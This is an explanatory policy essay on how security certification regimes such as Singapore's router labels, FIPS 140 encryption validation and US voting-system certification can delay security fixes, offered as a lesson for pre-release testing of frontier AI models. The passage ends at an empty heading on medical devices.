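# How safety certification requirements can lock in less secure AI practices

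## What a safety certificate certifies

A safety certificate is a statement by an outside body that a named product, process or organisation met a written standard when it was checked. Governments and large buyers rely on them for aircraft, medical devices, encryption software and home routers, and often make them a condition of sale. The requirement is meant to keep dangerous or badly made products off the market, but in some cases it has kept a worse practice in use after a better one was known and available, which is usually called lock-in. The problem has become pressing for AI because governments are deciding how far to test frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) before release, and some of the advice they receive draws on the mixed record of computer security.

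### The chain, followed on one router

Home routers in Singapore show every step on a product that most households own.

Certification starts with a standard, a set of requirements that a product can be checked against. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, for example, runs a four-level labelling scheme for internet-connected devices. According to Cybersecurity Magazine, a Level 1 device has no universal default password, and its developer must commit to software updates and have a policy for handling vulnerability reports. Level 2 adds secure communication protocols, secure storage of sensitive data and stronger authentication, according to Eleos Compliance's *Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*. The Level 1 password rule is an outcome-based requirement because it specifies a result and leaves the method open. One maker can print a random password on each box, while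 another can make the owner choose one during setup. A prescriptive requirement would specify the method itself, such as a twelve-character password on a sticker.

The next step is the evaluation, the tests and document checks that the certificate will be based on. At the scheme's higher levels, approved independent laboratories do this work. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) names the parties in terms that apply to any product. The router's maker is the applicant, the laboratory is the assessor, the agency is the certifier and the household is the audience. One body can hold two of these roles, but a maker that certifies its own router has a conflict of interest, which audits and liability can reduce.

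If the router passes, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issues the certificate. On 31 December 2025 it gave a Level 4 label, the highest, to a Singtel-branded Wi-Fi 7 router. The agency's public entry, *Singtel RTM7230T-D171-SGST* (2025), lists little beyond the model number, the registration number, the label level, the laboratory that checked the model (Setsco-An Security) and the expiry date, 30 December 2028.

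Taking part in a certification scheme is voluntary unless a separate rule requires it. Singapore's telecoms regulator requires a cybersecurity label on every home router sold there, although the scheme is voluntary for other devices. The label therefore works as a licence for routers, which cannot legally be sold there without it. In March 2026 the government announced that it would raise the compulsory level from 1 to 2 by 2027. Attackers use routers to get into home networks or as bots for attacks elsewhere (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)*, 2026).

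A purchasing rule can have much the same effect as a law. If the government buys only certified products, a vendor that depends on government contracts has little choice but to get certified. An article in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* argues that federal procurement could impose the licensing mandate that the 2026 US executive order on AI disclaims.

### What the certificate leaves out

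A certificate covers a particular version of a product. The clearest example is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Guidance from the Common Criteria (2004) distinguishes the certified product from a "changed" one, such as the certified product with patches applied to correct bugs. According to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, the certificate no longer applies when a product goes from v1.0 to v1.0.1. A vendor can extend the certificate to the new version only through a further maintenance process.

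Taken literally, the certificate covers the product only until the customer installs the fix. This is a nuisance if the label is voluntary, but if a law demands certified versions, it can force customers to choose between the fix and compliance. US government users of encryption software know this choice well from the FIPS 140 standard. The Singtel entry lists a model number but no software version, so a patched router presumably keeps its label. Losing it would be odd, because the scheme makes updates a condition of Level 1.

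The certificate also covers only the properties the laboratory examined. The draft text of ISO/IEC 15408-1, the formal standard behind the Common Criteria, warns purchasers that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of those properties and the methods used. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson gives the example of a fax machine certified as secure. The certificate confirms that the machine behaves as people expect a fax machine to behave, which does not include encrypting faxes.

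### Why anyone wants an outside check

The standard economic argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), where a "lemon" is a bad used car. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows x. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer therefore expects a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, and will not pay p for it. If the price falls, the best remaining cars leave the market and the expected value to a buyer is still only 75% of the price, so no car sells at any price.

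Security fits this model well. A household cannot see whether a router checks that an update came from the manufacturer, so a manufacturer that pays engineers to build the check has higher costs but a product that looks the same to buyers. Anderson argued that security had been a lemons market for generations, and cited an 1853 book on locksmithing that defended publishing the trade's secrets on the grounds that burglars already knew them and only the customers did not. Professional buyers often cannot judge security any better than households can. Anderson wrote that large technology companies may employ enough specialists to assess a product, but that banks do not.

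Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brands work when customers can find out that a product was bad and stop buying it, but with security they may never find out. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for properties that outsiders cannot identify without inside information, such as how extensively a developer tested a system before selling it. If customers go by the brand alone, as Anderson remarked, the vendor may as well spend its money on advertising as on security engineers. An independent evaluation is one of the few ways a careful maker can earn more by being careful.

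That is a good argument for having some outside check, but a weaker one for making it compulsory. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger modelled competitive markets in which consumers are poorly informed about quality. He found that the lemons problem was general in such markets, but that a minimum quality standard could leave society better or worse off. The lemons argument therefore cannot by itself justify minimum standards or licensing, and the details of the requirement matter.

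### Three ways for a requirement to backfire

A requirement can reward worse practice. By Anderson's account, a laboratory testing high-security locks around 2000 might have required them to resist picking for ten minutes without testing for bumping, or opening a lock by striking a specially cut key. By 2010 bumping tools had become a major threat. Under such a test, a manufacturer that had paid to make its locks resist bumping would earn the same certificate as one that had not. The lemons market therefore returns among certified products for every property the test omits. The damage is greater when a standard gives credit for an inferior method but not for the superior one.

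Requirements can also lack a workable way to grant exceptions. Under some regimes, nobody has the authority to grant one, or approval takes so long that it is useless. More generally, Cihon and colleagues write that certification criteria often prescribe a rigid set of actions, which stops applicants from finding better solutions case by case. For example, a router with no password, which the owner unlocks with a cryptographic key stored on a phone, might well be safer than one with a unique password, but it could still fail a checklist that requires an assessor to record the password.

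Finally, a requirement can keep a method in use after it is outdated, even if it may have been the best one available when the committee wrote the requirement. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI developers must use a certain dataset because it does well on demographic diversity. When better datasets appear, systems that follow the rule fall behind. This is not inevitable. Anderson noted that insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, had been prepared to withdraw certificates for locks and safes as attacks improved, while American laboratories seemed reluctant to, perhaps for fear of being sued.

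### Telling lock-in from ordinary bad security

Much bad security has nothing to do with certificates. Firms leave flaws unpatched because patching costs money, and people keep using old methods out of habit. One has to answer four questions before blaming a requirement for a bad outcome.

1. Was a better practice known and available at the time? Hindsight does not count, and a research result that nobody could yet buy or install counts for less than a finished product.
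2. Did the requirement block the better practice, or did cost or habit? The clearest evidence is someone who had the better option ready, wanted to use it and could not do so lawfully.
3. Was security worse as a result? This needs a comparison with what would have happened without the requirement, including the bad products that it kept out. A blocked patch might itself have been faulty.
4. How long did correction take? A rule that regulators repair in a month is a different sort of problem from one that lasts a decade.

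Singapore's labelling rule for routers has been slow to tighten, but it did not lock in less secure practice. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had issued 176 labels by July 2022, of which the Atlantic Council (2022) counted 148 at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 4. Many of the labels went to routers, for which Level 1 was already compulsory. Any manufacturer could apply for a higher level, and some were already meeting Level 2 about five years before the date by which the government plans to make it compulsory for routers. The agency's public product list, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, shows ASUS routers gaining Level 2 labels in February 2026, ahead of the change. Most manufacturers stopped at Level 1, perhaps because the higher levels cost too much or perhaps because customers did not ask for them. The counts are not enough to tell which.

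The verdict would be different if the rule had required new routers to carry the exact software that the laboratory tested. A manufacturer with a fix ready would then have had to hold it back until a repeat evaluation was finished, so the requirement would have blocked a better practice that was already available. The length of the delay and the harm it did would still need to be established.

### Where the comparison with AI comes from

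The case for reading this history as a warning about AI relies a good deal on *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 essay by Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former general counsel of the US National Security Agency. Baker starts in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one computer at once and defence and intelligence customers began to worry about their classified data. Many experts were sure that the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks that this is still the closest thing to an answer anyone has, and that it has been "at best a partial success". He sees the failures as largely a matter of politics and policy, so he expects them to reveal a lot about how AI safety and security standards will succeed and fail.

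The essay is one of eight case studies by experts whom Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered in December 2024. The office published their work in 2025. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* lists the fields as civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress testing, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The experts agreed that early design choices in a testing regime are hard to scale down or undo later. Baker described such choices as carrying the "DNA" of the historical moment that produced them. Strict testing before release, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, gives strong assurance of safety, but it can be expensive and slow to adapt.

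Microsoft's policy staff had hoped to find a field whose approach they could more or less copy. Amanda Craig Deckard, who leads the team, recalled in the opening episode of the company's podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, that when they compared notes the day after the workshop, none of the eight fields applied perfectly. In the closing episode, she drew a contrast relevant to lock-in between drugs and software. Drug regulation puts most of its effort into testing before sale, and the monitoring that should follow does not always happen, even where the rules require it. Software has had much less testing before sale, but it developed other practices, such as paying outside researchers who report flaws. The suggestion that extensive testing before sale draws effort away from later correction is plausible, though it rests here on one policy official's reading of the experts.

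Microsoft has a stake in how AI is tested because it develops frontier models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with US and UK government bodies that include testing them (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, 2026). It therefore has reason to prefer flexible testing to a fixed requirement, and in its summaries of the series it praises flexibility, though it also calls for more rigorous and standardised tests. Baker's judgement on computer security doesn't depend on Microsoft's word, since other work supports it. Anderson, writing five years earlier, called the world of one-off product evaluations "moribund". *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) presents the US government's first large evaluation scheme as a cautionary tale for anyone who wants to mandate security. There is less evidence for extending Baker's judgement to AI.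 That extension is a forecast by analogy, and the example of aviation, in the same Microsoft series, suggests that strict testing works rather well.

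## Certificates that a security fix cancels: the FIPS 140 case

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use software or hardware that has passed the tests in FIPS 140, a Federal Information Processing Standard. This requirement comes from a 2002 law on federal information security, according to the *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs the testing programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

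The programme dates from 1995 and met a real need. Before then, each government office evaluated encryption products itself, with no common requirements, and vendors had to help with every evaluation. Other buyers later adopted the standard, so a vendor without a certificate now loses more than federal sales. *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) lists the Common Criteria and the Pentagon's rules for its contractors among the schemes that used FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version, as their standard for encryption.

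### From source code to certificate

The certificate covers a cryptographic module, the part of a product that does the encrypting, which has a defined boundary. In a VPN program, the boundary would include the code that generates keys and encrypts data but not the code that draws the settings window.

The vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory to test the module. The laboratory checks the algorithms by giving them set inputs and comparing the outputs with known answers. It checks the module as a whole against a long list of statements that must be true. For each statement, the standard specifies what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. The requirements cover eleven areas and have four levels of strictness.

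The laboratory then sends its report to the government, where it waits for a reviewer. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), reviewers take full submissions in order of arrival and exchange comments with the laboratory until they have no more questions. The resulting certificate names the vendor, the exact version and the environment in which the laboratory tested it, and is normally valid for five years. To shorten the queue, NIST has also issued temporary two-year certificates, for which it relies more on the laboratory and checks less itself.

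As under the Common Criteria, the certificate does not carry over to a changed version. If the vendor changes one line of code to repair a flaw, the repaired version has no certificate, while the flawed version keeps its certificate. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), this is because the programme can vouch only for what a laboratory has tested.

NIST strongly recommends that agencies patch the flaw first and that vendors then get the new version validated quickly. It says each agency must decide for itself, because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make that choice. The body that issues the certificates therefore advises agencies to run software without one, even though they are still legally required to use validated modules. An official who follows this advice may have to explain the missing certificate to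 an auditor. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, has a policy for a validated module's update stream, meaning its latest patched versions, whether or not a laboratory has tested them.

### The shorter routes for fixes

A changed module does not always have to repeat the full validation process. The 2025 manual lists twelve kinds of submission, and four of them cover most code changes.

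| Change to the code | Testing | Must meet rules issued since the first validation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on security functions | Affected requirements only | No | Same certificate, new version |
| Repair of a catalogued vulnerability | Affected requirements and a reduced set of standard tests | Mostly no | Same certificate; flawed version normally removed |
| Other security changes, under 30% | Affected requirements and the full set of standard tests | Yes | New certificate, through the main queue |
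| Anything larger | Everything | Yes | New certificate, through the main queue |

The second row is the quick route for security fixes. It applies to flaws listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The laboratory must confirm that the vendor changed only what the repair needed, which keeps the review short but favours the smallest patch. Engineers who would rather rewrite the fragile code that produced the flaw may have to use the main queue, so the safer repair can take much longer to certify.

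NIST keeps separate queues for these smaller submissions and expects them to move faster, but the manual gives no number of days. Outsiders cannot easily measure how long they take, because the public list of modules under review shows only submissions that will end in a new certificate, and a CVE repair updates an existing one.

The quick route came only in the programme's twenty-third year. According to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018), an industry group worked on it for two years before NIST adopted it in May 2018. Thales sells validated hardware and took part in the work.

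While a repair waits for approval, the certificate usually still names the version with the known flaw. NIST can revoke the certificate or leave it active until the corrected version is ready, and it is more lenient with vendors who report their own problems. This is a sensible way to encourage reporting, but for a time, buyers who check the list of certified versions will find the flawed version and not the corrected one.

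### A flaw that only certified users had

OpenSSL is a free encryption library built into a great many products. In 2007, Steve Marquess of the Open Source Software Institute, who was handling the library's FIPS 140 validation, announced on the OpenSSL mailing list that it had a serious flaw in its random number generation. Software makes encryption keys from random numbers. A generator produces those numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and anyone who can guess the seed has a good chance of working out the keys.

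FIPS 140 requires a module to test its own random number generator. Geoff Lowe of Secure Computing Corporation found that, in version 1.1.1 of OpenSSL's validated module, a coding error in this self-test stopped the generator from seeding itself afterwards. The generator kept using the key and seed left over from the test, and its only fresh input was the date and time. This made its output, especially the first few numbers, far easier to predict than it should have been. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2007-5502.

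The flaw made random numbers predictable only for people who had switched on the validated module's FIPS mode, which the government required. Ordinary OpenSSL did not have the flaw, and programs that used the validated module without FIPS mode were not affected.

Stephen Henson, an OpenSSL developer, had already written two patches, the simplest direct repair and a workaround that did not change the generator's code. Neither could go into the validated module without the programme's approval. Marquess sent the workaround to the laboratory and described the process as "glacially slow". He published the flaw before any approved fix existed, hoping to limit disruption for the many products built on version 1.1.1.

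Marquess explained in the follow-up that FIPS 140-2 drew a further boundary around each algorithm, and that changes inside it took considerably more time and effort to approve. The workaround was chosen because it stayed outside this boundary. The generator had a second bug, in another required self-test, that could only be corrected inside the boundary. This bug was not a security hole, but the programme wanted both bugs corrected together, which delayed the repair of the dangerous one. Marquess guessed that approval might take as little as a couple of weeks, but would not commit to it.

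In the meantime the programme declared the generator non-compliant. Since nearly all encryption software needs random numbers, this amounted to revoking the whole module. The programme thus withdrew its approval before an approved replacement was ready, although the usual account is that the government went on certifying broken software. Federal users could keep the broken, revoked module, install an unapproved patch or switch to another vendor's product.

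This is still a very clear case of a blocked fix. The patches existed, their author was ready to release them, and the only obstacle that Marquess described was approval. The harm is harder to judge. Neither announcement mentions an attack, and if approval did come within weeks, the delay was short. Marquess was also a frustrated applicant, which may have biased the account, but its technical details are specific enough for others to have checked them.

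### Dual EC, and several hundred passes

The other OpenSSL case began with Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that few people trusted. It computes random numbers from two fixed points on an elliptic curve. *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* (Edge, 2014) explains that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that links them, and that anyone with that number could predict the generator's output after seeing 32 bytes of it. Many people believe that the US National Security Agency (NSA) chose the points and kept the number. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned about the generator in 2007, and in September 2013 NIST advised against using it.

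Edge also wrote that FIPS 140-2 made Dual EC mandatory, which is a common mistake. A module needed a generator from the NIST standard SP 800-90A, which included four. A few weeks later a reader, DavidJohnston (2014), pointed out in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* that any one of them would do. A vendor could therefore pass without implementing Dual EC.

Certification did impose a narrower constraint, which ruled out the safer option for one generator, Dual EC. The NIST standard let implementers generate their own points, which would have protected them from anyone holding a secret about the official pair. OpenSSL's developers asked their laboratory whether they had a choice, and Marquess reported in another announcement to the OpenSSL list, in December 2013, that they did not. Anyone who included Dual EC and wanted a certificate had to use the official points, which people distrusted.

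Marquess included the generator because a sponsor had asked for everything in the standard. He knew of its poor reputation but was willing to implement any official algorithm, and he left it switched off by default. A validation took a year on average, and years could pass before the next one, so it also made sense to include as much as possible while sponsors were paying. Slow and expensive testing can therefore make a module larger than its users need, and every extra algorithm adds code that may contain errors.

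Stephen Checkoway and Matt Green of Johns Hopkins University found that OpenSSL's version of the Dual EC random number generator did not work at all. FIPS 140-2 required a generator to compare each block of output with the previous one, to detect a stuck generator. The first block has nothing to be compared with, so the software stores it for the next comparison and does not output it. OpenSSL's code failed to advance the generator to its next state at that step. In normal use, the check then reported that the generator was stuck, and no random numbers came out.

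The validated code had nevertheless passed the government's algorithm tests several hundred times, across the original validation and later ones. The tests compare output with known answers, and a generator that throws away its first block would fail them. The laboratories therefore ran the code in a special test mode that skipped that step and that no customer would ever use.

The fix added a single line. Marquess published it but said it was of academic interest only, because any change to the source code meant that the modified code was no longer validated. The team chose to go through revalidation to remove Dual EC altogether instead of repairing it.

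This is a poor example of a harmful delay, because the bug made a suspect generator unusable and repairing it would probably have made users less safe. The bug also proved that nobody had been relying on OpenSSL's version, since anyone who tried would have noticed at once. The case better illustrates the limits of the tests, since a module can match every known answer and still fail the first time somebody switches it on.

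The stuck-generator check links the two cases. OpenSSL's developers could have written a new and better version, but the 2007 module had lost its approval partly over this check. Marquess said that the programme "abhors novelty" and that the developers had strong reason to stay with what it had accepted before. This is one developer's explanation of one design choice, but it is direct testimony that fear of a failed evaluation kept an engineer from trying a better design, evidence that a list of certificates cannot provide.

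### How much certified code stays frozen

Two incidents in one library are too few to show how common the problem is. The broadest figure so far comes from *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a 2026 post on security specialist Ryan Hurst's blog, Unmitigated Risk. In the dataset Hurst compiled from public FIPS 140-3 records, 324 of 415 validated modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation.

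The 78% figure is not the share of modules with known vulnerabilities. According to Gervis, NIST issued the first FIPS 140-3 certificate only in 2023, so many of these modules are young and may have needed no repair. Some vendors may also have shipped a patch without waiting for validation, as NIST recommends, which would make their customers safer than the record suggests. Larger changes lead to a new certificate with a new number, so the old entry can look untouched even though the vendor has replaced the product. A better measure would take only the modules with a known vulnerability and count the days until a validated fix appeared.

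Hurst acknowledges in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, published on Unmitigated Risk, that the certification record is a starting point and reveals almost nothing about whether the shipped code behaves as the evaluators assumed. Hurst also discloses advising Binarly, a security firm whose researchers had recently found flaws in U-Boot. U-Boot starts up many small devices and checks their software, and several validated modules rely on versions of it. The advisory role doesn't make the count wrong, but Binarly gains when buyers worry about old device software.

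Hurst notes that much of that start-up code lies outside the boundary of the certified module. The certificate gives no assurance about code outside the boundary, but it is less clear that the certificate stops anyone from patching it. Vendors may be neglecting it for the usual reasons of cost and habit. Peter Hesse, commenting under the first post, blames the rules instead. He thinks vendors leave bugs alone because any change sends them back to the queue for a year or more, at great expense. This is roughly right for substantial changes, but it overlooks the quick route for CVE repairs.

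### A year in the queue, and a shared expiry date

The public list does at least show the main queue, and the research project sec-certs saves copies of the list. An Intel module spent at least 341 days on it from June 2025, 250 before review began and 91 after (sec-certs, *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*). An Amazon module spent at least 377 days, 329 before review began and 48 after (sec-certs, *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*). In both cases, most of the delay was waiting for review, which more reviewers could shorten without loosening the tests.

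Both companies were seeking new certificates, so neither figure measures how long a CVE repair takes. They do suggest how long a vendor might wait if its fix is too broad for the quick route. The averages are worse, according to Gervis, who runs a company that sells a faster way to get certified. He says the government's part of the process rose from an average of 367 days under FIPS 140-2 to 542 under FIPS 140-3.

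Geomys, which makes the Go programming language's encryption module, reported in its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that the module's first version had entered review on 4 December 2025 and had received no comments eleven weeks later. The next version had already shipped to programmers and had passed its algorithm and functional tests, but it could not join the review queue because it needed a separate certificate for its source of randomness. The laboratory had apparently not asked for some of the data that NIST's reviewers might want, under test procedures that Geomys could not find published anywhere.

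The queue has probably become shorter since then. On 30 November 2026, NIST (2026) listed 181 modules, only 13 of which were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had reached that stage within the previous five weeks, while the other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been there since 2025. The later stages can still take months. An Entrust module that joined the list on 12 June, according to sec-certs' *Entrust AuthorityTM Security Kernel*, was still going through comments in late November.

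Many vendors had been working to the same deadline of 21 September 2026, when every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate became "historical". NIST had published the date years ahead. The software still worked, and agencies may keep a historical module if they judge the risk acceptable. But they "should not include" such modules in new purchases, according to the official wording that Allison quotes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. Vendors mainly lost future sales. Gervis had calculated a year earlier that a vendor starting from scratch would be certified in October 2027 at the earliest, and would be shut out of new federal business for at least a year.

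A common expiry date works against lock-in in one respect, since it pushes buyers off old modules. But a module whose maker had validated every repair became historical on the same day as one that nobody had touched in years. Customers can also find that the version they use won't be certified under the new standard. Gervis gives the example of an application that runs on version 5 of a Linux system whose maker certifies only version 6 under that standard. To go on selling to the government, the application's owner must rebuild for version 6 or find a certified library from another supplier. Moving to newer software may well improve security, but the expiry date determines when it happens.

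### What a delay costs

Whether to wait for a certificate before patching depends on two risks. An attacker may exploit the flaw during the wait, and a patch that no laboratory has tested may itself do damage. A simple model helps compare these risks.

Let h be the chance that someone exploits the flaw against a particular agency on any given day, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of getting through one day unharmed is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T days is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. For small h this is very close to exp(−hT), so the risk over the whole wait is

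R(T) = 1 − exp(−hT).

If h is 0.1%, a number chosen only for illustration, the risk is about 29% over the Intel module's 341 days and about 0.7% over a week, which is long enough for an agency to try out a patch on a few machines.

For the other risk, let q be the chance that the patch does harm that formal validation would have caught, and let k be the cost of that harm as a multiple of the cost of a break-in. Patching after a week is the better choice as long as q × k is less than R(341) − R(7). If a bad patch costs as much as a break-in (k = 1), the break-even values of q are these:

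| Daily chance of exploitation, h | Risk over 7 days | Risk over 341 days | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.34% | 0.33% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 29% | 28% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 97% | 90% |

At h = 0.1%, waiting makes sense only if validation would catch serious harm in more than about one patch in four, which seems very unlikely for a small repair. The threshold drops to about 3% if a bad patch does ten times as much harm as a break-in, and much further for an obscure flaw that hardly anyone can exploit, so waiting is sometimes reasonable. But a shorter wait removes most of the problem, since even at h = 0.1% a two-week approval carries a risk of only 1.4%. The speed of the CVE route, which is unpublished, therefore matters more than almost anything else about the programme.

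In practice, h tends to jump when a vendor publishes a patch, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. A rule that lets the vendor publish the patch but keeps customers from installing it would leave them exposed just as h rises.

AI is probably pushing h up. Hurst argues that AI tools are getting much better at finding exploitable errors in old code, while the certified code stays the same. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind, and thought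 that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This evidence doesn't give a value for h, and the report covered attacks in general, not attacks on validated modules specifically. In the model, though, doubling h from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the risk over 341 days from 29% to 49%, while the risk over a week rises only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

Hurried patching also carries risk. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The NSA's was the only one of these outages publicly attributed to hurried patching. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack,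 and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

FIPS validation probably would not have prevented such an outage. Laboratories check whether a module meets the encryption standard, not how a patch will behave on a particular agency's network. The agency can find that out by installing the patch on a few machines first, which in the example takes a week and carries a 0.7% risk.

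## Unpatched voting machines and medical devices

Under FIPS 140, repairing the code cancels the certificate. Other approval regimes discourage patches less directly. A maker may hold back a fix because approval is slow and expensive, or because it wrongly believes the fix needs approval. American voting machines and medical devices give examples of both.

### What a change to a voting machine requires

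The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems against its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. A system includes the ballot scanners and the office computers that prepare ballots and add up results. An accredited laboratory tests each system, and the commission certifies one specific configuration. States then check the system against their own laws, and state or local officials decide what to buy. The federal programme is voluntary, but most states now require federal certification, according to *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026).

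Changes to a certified voting system also need approval. Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, a manufacturer that puts an unapproved modification into use risks losing the system's certification and its own right to submit other systems. The laboratory tests the changed part, everything the change affects and the system as a whole. A minor change can avoid most of that testing, but it still needs the laboratory's endorsement and the commission's written approval. States may add their own review. Iowa's rules require vendors to report any change to the state's examiners, who classify it themselves (Iowa Legislature, 2025).

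Until November 2019, software changes could hardly ever go through the minor-change route. A 2009 notice from the commission excluded software and firmware modifications. A later edition of its manual allowed minor changes to include software, but for some years the commission still applied the route mainly to hardware, because a software change often meant a new version of the system.

### Why certified systems ran on Windows 7

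In July 2019 the Associated Press reported that the vast majority of the country's 10,000 election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or an older operating system to prepare ballots and count votes. Microsoft was due to stop issuing free patches for Windows 7 on 14 January 2020. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, noted in its *Written Comment for Election Security Forum* (2019) that officials in Pennsylvania had just bought systems whose software would lose its security updates shortly after delivery.

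The certification rule slowed patches while Microsoft was still issuing them. CDT told the commission that the process had delayed critical updates by months or years and gave vendors a strong incentive to avoid updating at all. Recertification after a fix took weeks or even months, according to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft* (2019). At a commission forum in August 2019, Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that officials should not have to choose between a system with known flaws and a patched one that was no longer certified.

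Faster certification would not have removed every obstacle to patching, because officials cannot legally change a system once military personnel begin absentee voting, 45 days before an election. Louisiana's top election official, Kyle Ardoin, told the forum that an important patch arriving three or four weeks before an election would have to wait.

The rule is a weaker explanation for why so many systems were still on Windows 7. Microsoft had promised ten years of support when it launched Windows 7 in 2009, so manufacturers knew roughly when support would end. Windows 10 came out in 2015, but in September 2019 the largest vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), still had no certified Windows 10 system on the market, although one was being tested. Yet the U.S. Election Assistance Commission certified twelve ES&S systems between the start of 2016 and May 2019, including a new major version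 in July 2018 (*Certified Voting Systems*, 2026), and each was an opportunity to move to Windows 10.

The Associated Press found that newer systems from Dominion, another large vendor subject to the same federal rule, did not have the Windows 7 problem. Certification probably made upgrading less attractive to ES&S, because a new operating system would have required more testing, but it did not prevent ES&S from upgrading. Ardoin estimated that moving to Windows 10 would also cost customers about $670 per machine before testing and installation, according to Route Fifty's *Windows 7 machines prompt new election security worries* (2019).

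The commission declined to decertify the old systems. Its commissioners told a House committee that a system running unsupported software would fail certification if submitted now, but that they had no "grounds to decertify" ES&S products already certified, according to CyberScoop's *Election commission says it won't de-certify voting systems running old versions*. The rules also did not specify how long an operating system had to remain supported after certification, so a vendor could get a system certified shortly before its security updates ended and keep the certificate afterwards.

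Abrupt decertification could have left counties without usable machines before the 2020 election. Microsoft avoided the immediate problem by offering free Windows 7 patches for certified voting systems through 2020. Microsoft's *Extending free Windows 7 security updates to voting systems* (2019) called the certification requirements "a major barrier" to upgrading voting machines. Microsoft was selling Windows 10, so it had an interest in blaming the rules for slow upgrades, but CDT, which had no such interest, made the same complaint.

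### Smaller changes get a faster route

Two months later, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *NOC 19-01* (2019) opened the minor-change route to software. It covers changes that update a discrete component, leave the vote-counting logic alone and do not harm accuracy or security. The laboratory may test the change, but the work should take less than about 100 hours. Many Windows patches should fit these limits, but a new version of Windows probably would not.

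The programme's director issued this as a clarification of the existing manual, with no new law or guidelines. That suggests the commission could have done it years earlier, and that its own reading of the rules was much of the obstacle.

The current manual also allows an emergency waiver for changes needed just before an election, but only if the manufacturer shows that the system cannot be used in the election without the change. An ordinary security patch would probably not qualify, because a machine with a known security hole can still count votes.

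The underlying guidelines have changed much more slowly. Most certified systems are still certified to the 2005 version, which is older than Windows 7. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 in February 2021 and certified the first system under it in July 2025, almost four and a half years later. In April 2026, only two of the 88 systems on its list met version 2.0. By October there were four, according to the commission's *Certified Voting Systems*, and one of these, from the nonprofit VotingWorks, took nearly two years to be certified. More should follow, since seven of the eight entries in the commission's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) are for version 2.0.

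Certification under the old guidelines no longer does much to prevent patching. All ES&S voting systems in use are still certified under those guidelines, but they may receive security updates, bug fixes and replacements for obsolete parts, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). This grandfathering is sensible because a county can repair its old machines without first buying a system that meets the new guidelines.

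Susan Greenhalgh, an election security advocate, nevertheless wrote in Democracy Docket's *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?* that certified voting systems were still running Windows 7 in autumn 2025. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *NOC 26-01* (2026) lets the commission delist systems that nobody uses or supports any longer, which presumably leaves a Windows 7 system certified for as long as a county uses it.

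President Trump removed the last commissioners in July 2026. Without them, staff can still certify systems, but they cannot update the guidelines or adjust the certification requirements. The commission also lacked a quorum from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A certification agency without a quorum can keep applying an outdated requirement that it has no power to correct.

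### The medical device rule that makers misread

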